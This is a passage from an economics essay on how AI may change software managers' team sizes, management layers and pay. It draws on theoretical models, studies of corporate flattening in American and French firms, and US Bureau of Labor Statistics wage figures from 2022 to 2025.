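| Both floors 0.02, first manager uses AI better | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.35 | 1.18 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Floors 0.02 and 0.04, equal use of AI | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.18 | 1.33 | 1.49 | 1.52 |
| Floors 0.02 and 0.04, first manager uses AI better | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.60 | 1.57 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| No floors, first manager uses AI better | 1.00 | 1.73 | 2.03 | 2.20 | 2.29 | 2.30 |

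When the floors differ, the gap rises above its long-run level only if the manager with the lower floor approaches her ceiling faster. With these numbers, she has to use AI at least 2.5 times as effectively as the other manager, because routine work takes up more of her time at the start and AI has more to remove before she gets near her ceiling.

Farach proves a similar result for a whole group of managers, but the theorem applies only if, in every pair with different floors, the manager with the lower floor approaches her ceiling faster. In an illustration with 20 managers, the Gini coefficient of their pay, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and close to 1 when one person earns nearly everything, rises to 0.279 with ten units of AI and eventually settles at 0.228. When the lower-floor managers approach their ceilings more slowly, the coefficient is 0.131 with ten units and never exceeds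 0.228.

If managers differ greatly in how well they use AI, their pay could stay unequal for most of their careers, even in the case where the gap eventually closes. For example, *γK* would have to rise from 4 to about 520 for the bank's manager to get within 1 percent of her ceiling of 50.

American team sizes have become more unequal, though not necessarily because of AI. Harter reports that the average number of direct reports rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025, largely because the share of teams with 25 or more people grew by two percentage points. The median stayed at five to six. By Farach's rule, with a labour share of 0.6, a manager with 25 direct reports would earn about 2.4 times as much as one with six. The rule is unlikely to hold across a whole economy, since many large teams do simple work that needs little supervision. It is more plausible for managers in the same company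 whose engineers do similar work.

### The managers who lose their teams

Farach holds the number of available managers fixed. If 125 first-line managers at the bank have eight engineers each and AI lets each run a team of 24, they can all have full teams only if the bank employs 3,000 engineers instead of 1,000. That could happen if cheaper software increased demand enough.

If the bank keeps 1,000 engineers and all 125 managers, teams stay at eight engineers. Under the sharing rule, managers' pay still rises by about 28 percent, because less coordination leaves more time for useful work. If the bank instead keeps only the 42 managers it needs, their pay nearly doubles. The other 83 have no teams, and the model leaves out the possibility that they would offer to run one for lower pay.

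If all 125 managers are equally good and can return to engineering, the 83 who lose their posts will accept any management salary above an engineer's. Competition then pushes the pay of the remaining 42 down to roughly what an engineer earns, plus enough to make up for the less pleasant parts of the job. The larger teams don't raise the managers' pay, and the bank or its customers keep the gain.

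Managers aren't equally good, though, and in Lucas's model the least talented would go back to engineering. Suppose each engineer produces software worth $300,000 a year, the best of the 125 managers makes engineers 5 percent more productive than the worst does, and the rest are spread evenly between them. A manager can then earn an engineer's pay plus a premium equal to the value of what her team produces beyond what it would under the least able manager who still has a team. The table gives that premium, rounded to the nearest $10,000.

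| Manager's rank | Premium with 125 teams of 8 | Premium with 42 teams of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| 21st | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| 42nd | $80,000 | None |
| 100th | $20,000 | None, returns to engineering |

When teams grow from eight engineers to 24, the best manager earns no more than before, and every other manager earns less. The best manager's advantage now applies to three times as many engineers, which raises her pay. But 83 good managers have no team, so the bank can replace her with someone much closer to her in ability, which lowers her pay by the same amount.

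The result depends on how evenly talent is spread. If one manager makes engineers 2 percentage points more productive than anybody else could, that lead is worth $48,000 a year with eight engineers and $144,000 with 24. Outstanding managers can therefore earn more even when good ones earn less. The calculation also depends on managers helping each of 24 people as much as they helped each of eight, which is optimistic unless AI frees their time.

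Pay at a real bank would probably adjust more slowly. An outsider doesn't know the bank's systems or its engineers, and employers are often reluctant to cut the salaries of people they want to keep. Competition from surplus managers would more likely lead first to smaller raises and lower offers to new managers. Some of the 83 may also find teams to manage elsewhere, unless other firms are also giving each manager a larger team at the same time.

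### Which management layers does AI replace?

AI could also take over a manager's work instead of helping her run a larger team. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, a firm gives each task to whichever person or AI agent has the lowest cost, including a penalty for the risk of unreliable work, breaches of regulations and damage to the firm's reputation. If planning a team's work costs a bank $50,000 a year in a manager's time and $5,000 with AI, the bank switches to AI unless it expects AI's mistakes to cost at least $45,000 more than the manager's.

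Replacing senior managers saves the most because they cost the most, but it is also hardest because their decisions are less routine and they carry more responsibility. The paper multiplies the incentive to replace people at each level by the feasibility of replacing them. The table applies this to a firm with four management layers and a pay ratio of 1.4, using invented feasibility figures and assuming that AI costs almost nothing.

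| Level | Human cost, relative to an engineer | Feasibility, case A | Exposure, case A | Feasibility, case B | Exposure, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top manager | 3.84 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Third layer | 2.74 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Second layer | 1.96 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| First-line manager | 1.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Engineer | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

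Middle managers are the most exposed in case A, and first-line managers are the most exposed in case B. The cases differ only in how feasible it is to replace the second and third layers, which the paper doesn't estimate. The paper therefore explains how middle managers could be the most exposed but gives no evidence that they are.

Its result on flattening, that AI never increases the best number of layers, also depends on a strong assumption that already contains much of the conclusion. The paper assumes that once AI is available, a firm with more layers than it would choose using only people can remove one without raising its costs.

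Removing a layer of management lowers the top manager's cost in this model, whereas pay rises in Farach's model. This model assumes that the ratio between the cost of a manager and the cost of someone one layer below grows with the number of layers. If the ratio is 1.4 with four layers, it is 1.3 with three, so removing a layer lowers the top manager's cost from 3.84 to 2.20 times an engineer's. These costs include coordination as well as pay, and the paper doesn't model wages, so this isn't a forecast of salaries.

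The paper is more useful for showing how a change in one span spreads through a hierarchy. It counts posts from the top down, so if the chief executive's span doubles and the other spans stay the same, every level below doubles in size. A firm that needs a given number of engineers has to count from the bottom up instead. With 1,296 engineers and a span of six throughout, it has 259 managers:

| Which spans double to 12 | First-line managers | Second layer | Third layer | Top | Total |
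|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 216 | 36 | 6 | 1 | 259 |
| First-line managers' | 108 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 130 |
| Second layer's | 216 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 238 |
| Third layer's | 216 | 36 | 3 | 1 | 256 |

Doubling the size of first-line teams removes 129 management posts and halves every layer except the top one. The 108 first-line managers who lose their teams can't easily move up, because the number of posts above them falls from 43 to 22. If AI instead helps the second layer supervise more managers, the firm loses only 21 posts, all above the first line. Those 21 managers could still compete for first-line posts and hold down pay there, even though no first-line posts have disappeared.

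## What do pay records show, now and after earlier flattening?

In May 2025, the typical manager of computer staff in the United States earned 1.29 times as much as the typical software developer, the same ratio as in 2022. Pay did change in two earlier episodes of flattening, both before modern AI. In large American firms, the pay gap between the chief executive and the managers below widened. French manufacturers that dropped a layer ended up with better-paid people in the layers they kept.

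### Closer to the chief executive

Rajan and Wulf (2006), in *The Flattening Firm*, studied job descriptions, reporting lines and pay at more than 300 large American firms between 1986 and 1998. Over that period, more managers reported directly to the chief executive, and fewer levels separated the chief executive from division heads, such as the person who runs a bank's card business.

Rajan and Wulf found that division heads earned about 3 percent less when the chief executive had one standard deviation more direct reports, after adjusting for the year, the size of the firm and division, and the number of levels up to the chief executive. Before these adjustments, division heads' median salary and bonus was higher when the chief executive had more direct reports, at $322,100 for ten or more and $225,950 for one to three. Some of that difference is inflation, because firms were flatter in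 later years.

Division heads' pay was more strongly related to their distance from the chief executive than to the number of colleagues at their level. Those one standard deviation further away earned about 11 percent less. So a division head who moved up a level probably gained pay, while one who only acquired more colleagues at the same level lost slightly. This is a correlation, and it may arise because firms keep their most important divisions closest to the top.

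When the number of people reporting directly to the chief executive rose by one standard deviation, the per-level gap in salary and bonus between division heads and the chief executive grew by about 11 percent of its average. This counts against Simon's theory that pay rises by a fixed ratio from one level to the next. It fits the theory that high pay is a prize managers compete for, but it also fits a custom that sets the top salary rather than the ratio.

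The supervision explanation fits the evidence less well, because it predicts higher pay for people whose boss has more direct reports, and these division heads earned less. Flatter firms gave division heads more long-term incentives, such as shares and options, which might have motivated them instead. But these incentives did not grow noticeably when a given firm became flatter.

In *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, Guadalupe and Wulf used trade liberalisation to test the effects of tougher competition, and found that it made large American firms flatter and raised division managers' total pay. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 3 percent fall, which covers only salary and bonus. Competition could also have raised pay directly, by making good managers more valuable whether or not the firm removed layers.

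These managers ran whole divisions, so their pay is a loose guide to what happens to someone who leads a team of eight engineers.

### When French manufacturers dropped a layer

*The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* (Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg, 2015) looks further down the hierarchy, using records from most French manufacturing firms from 2002 to 2007. It sorts employees by occupation into up to four layers: clerks and blue-collar workers, supervisors, senior staff, and chief executives or directors. It then compares average hourly pay in each layer before and after a firm dropped a layer.

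The table shows how pay changed relative to the general trend. The labels apply to the usual case, in which the firm drops its top layer.

| Layers | Workers | Supervisors | Senior staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| From four to three | +1% | +4% | +14% |
| From three to two | +6% | +28% | none left |
| From two to one | +18% | none left | none left |

When firms removed a layer, average pay rose in every remaining layer, and it rose most in the new top layer. Average pay fell in all existing layers when firms added one.

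This is what one would expect in a knowledge hierarchy. If the bank removes the people who answer the rarest questions, the level below has to answer them, so the bank needs more knowledgeable people at that level and has to pay them more. The pay records don't fit a fixed pay ratio between levels, because senior staff's average pay rose about 10 percent relative to supervisors' when the layer above senior staff disappeared.

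However, few individuals got a raise of this size. Caliendo and colleagues found that firms changed a layer's average pay mainly by changing who worked in it. Firms that dropped layers tended to end up with more experienced workers, so the French pattern is bad for beginners. A manager who keeps her job is also unlikely to get 14 percent more.

Some of the change could also come from new job titles. If a firm reclassifies a highly paid senior manager as a supervisor, the average supervisor's pay rises even though nobody earns more. The economists checked the distribution of pay within firms and found that lower wages had risen too, which relabelling can't explain. Average pay across each firm rose by only 0.6 percent relative to trend, compared with 13 percent in the remaining layers, because the firms had lost their best-paid posts.

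These firms also shrank in the year they dropped a layer, with total hours falling by about 8 percent and value added by about 5 percent. One firm that went from three layers to two lost ten workers, a supervisor and its top layer. Average pay rose by 3 percent among its remaining workers and 13 percent among its supervisors. Average pay fell in firms that shrank but kept all their layers, so shrinking alone doesn't explain such increases.

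Caliendo and colleagues warn that none of these results are causal effects. The results are also hard to apply to AI because the study subtracted trends that affected all firms, partly so that improvements in information technology would not distort the results, and AI is such an improvement. The results show what firms do when demand for their products changes, and firms may respond differently when a new technology makes managers' work easier.

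### American pay since 2022

The latest official American pay figures are the Bureau of Labor Statistics' for May 2025. The table compares the median pay of developers and managers in those figures with the medians in the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2022*. Half of the people in an occupation earn more than the median.

| Occupation | May 2022 | May 2025 | Change | After inflation |
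|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | $127,260 | $135,980 | +6.9% | −2.8% |
| Computer and information systems managers | $164,070 | $175,140 | +6.7% | −2.9% |

Consumer prices rose about 10 percent over those three years (the Bureau of Labor Statistics' price index went from 292.3 to 321.5), so both groups could buy slightly less with their pay than in 2022. The ratio between the two groups' pay stayed at 1.29.

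AI is unlikely to be the main reason developers' real pay fell. Nearly all of the fall came in the two years before May 2024, when prices rose quickly, and salaries often take time to catch up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put developers' median pay at $133,080 in May 2024. Over the following year, while AI was improving, their pay almost kept pace with prices.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that prices rose another 4.2 percent in the year to May 2026. To keep up, the median developer would have needed to earn about $141,800 a year by then.

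Computer programmers earned a median of $100,390 in May 2025, 26 percent less than developers. Programmers' pay had risen 16 percent since 2019, compared with 24.5 percent for the median occupation, according to Wagedex, a website that republishes the official data. That fits the idea that straightforward coding has become less valuable, but about half of those six years came before ChatGPT's release, and programmers' jobs had been disappearing for decades.

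The number of managers grew by 26 percent between the two surveys, from 533,220 to 670,570, while the number of developers grew by 10 percent. Flattening at software companies had not produced a national surplus of computer managers by May 2025. Many of these managers work outside technology companies, for employers that may have been hiring while Meta and Amazon were cutting.

### Managers and senior engineers

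The ratio of 1.29 compares the pay of a typical manager with that of a typical developer. Developers include recent graduates, so the ratio doesn't measure the raise an engineer gets for becoming a manager. A fairer comparison would be between a staff engineer and an engineering manager, who get the same base pay at GitLab.

The spread of pay within each occupation suggests that GitLab isn't unusual. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a developer at the 75th percentile earned $161,480 in May 2022, only 2 percent less than the median manager. A manager at the 25th percentile earned $127,180, almost exactly as much as the median developer. Much of the apparent premium for managing people may therefore reflect experience. The data don't include job levels, so they can't show whether a particular firm pays its staff engineers and managers equally.

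The ratio also varies between cities. The next table uses average rather than median pay, for May 2022.

| Metropolitan area | Developers | Managers | Pay ratio | Developers per manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Jose | $234,540 | $279,960 | 1.19 | 4.2 |
| San Francisco | $181,620 | $231,290 | 1.27 | 2.6 |
| Seattle | $155,680 | $200,450 | 1.29 | 6.6 |
| Dallas | $120,520 | $161,350 | 1.34 | 2.4 |
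| New York | $142,830 | $223,410 | 1.56 | 2.5 |

Across the ten areas with the most developers, the pay gap between managers and developers is hardly related to the number of developers per manager. Seattle has the most developers per manager, but New York has the widest pay gap. This is only weak evidence against the idea that managers earn more because they have larger teams, since developers per manager is a poor measure of team size. San Jose's gap may be narrow because so many of its developers are senior specialists, and New York's may be wide because some of its managers run technology for large banks.

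These figures also can't show whether engineers with AI skills earn more, because they sort people by occupation, not skill. Comparing job advertisements that mention AI with those that don't could be badly misleading, because pay also varies by place. The average developer in San Jose earned 76 percent more than the national average in 2022, before most employers were asking for AI skills. If AI jobs are concentrated there, the advertisements would show a large premium even if the skills added nothing to pay. A fair estimate would compare jobs in the same place and at the same level of seniority.

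### How averages change when nobody gets a raise

**Fewer juniors.** Suppose the bank pays 100 senior engineers $180,000 each and 250 juniors $100,000 each, an average of about $123,000. If it stops replacing juniors who leave until only 200 juniors remain, the average rises to about $127,000. A manager on $200,000 then earns 1.58 times the average engineer's pay instead of 1.63, although no salary has changed.

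Something like this may already have happened. The lowest-paid tenth of developers earned less than $71,280 in 2022 and less than $82,460 in 2025. After inflation, that threshold rose by 5 percent while the median fell. Employers may have hired fewer beginners or paid them more, but these figures can't show which.

**Managers who return to engineering.** Suppose the firm with 1,000 engineers doubles the size of its teams, and the 109 managers it can spare all become engineers but keep their salaries of $210,000. If the other engineers earn $150,000, average engineering pay rises by 4 percent. A remaining manager on $210,000 then earns 1.35 times the average engineer's pay, down from 1.40, although nobody's salary has changed. Meta has moved managers into individual contributor roles, so its pay data could show this effect.

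Anyone who compares managers' and engineers' total pay in two different years could mistake a change in the stock market for a change in what managers are worth. Suppose a manager receives a $200,000 salary and $100,000 in shares, while an engineer receives $180,000 and $40,000. The manager's total is 1.36 times the engineer's. If the share price doubles before they receive the shares, the ratio rises to 1.54. If the price halves, the ratio falls to 1.25.

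The official wage figures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, by contrast include base pay, commissions and production bonuses but not other bonuses, and the bureau does not list shares as wages. On this measure, the manager earns only 1.11 times as much as the engineer, and changes in share prices don't affect the ratio. If AI led companies to reward their best managers with shares, these figures would not show it.

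If a weaker market for managers lowers only new offers at first, average pay changes little because few managers are hired each year. If the bank has 42 managers and replaces four a year at salaries 10 percent lower, its average falls by only about 1 percent a year. Inflation can lower real pay faster. A manager whose salary stayed the same in the year to May 2026 lost about 4 percent of its purchasing power, and the bank did not have to announce a pay cut.

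### AI's effect on managers' pay

None of these studies isolates the effect of AI on managers' pay. The American and French firms flattened before modern AI existed. The official wage figures don't show which employers use AI or how many people report to each manager, so they can't show how pay changes for a first-line manager whose team doubles.

Pay records allow a rough check of Ide and Talamàs's prediction that autonomous AI greatly raises the pay of the most knowledgeable people. The best-paid tenth of developers earned more than $198,100 in 2022 and more than $214,670 in 2025. After inflation, that threshold fell by about 1.5 percent. These developers did slightly better than the median developer, but there is no sign of the very large gains the model predicts. This doesn't refute the model, because the figures leave out pay in shares and AI agents were much less capable in May 2025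 than they are now.

Managers' pay may have become more unequal, as Farach's model predicts when some managers use AI better than others. Their average pay rose by 10.6 percent between 2022 and 2025, to $192,160, while the median rose by only 6.7 percent, so the highest-paid managers must have gained more than those in the middle. AI is one possible reason, but hiring more managers in expensive cities or high-paying industries, or giving senior executives larger raises, could have had the same effect.

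The May 2026 figures will be more informative about coding agents, but they will still be slow to reflect changes. If the Bureau again combines three years of survey answers, some will date from November 2023. The Bureau updates older wages to the current date using average changes, which could hide a sudden shift in what a few employers pay their managers.
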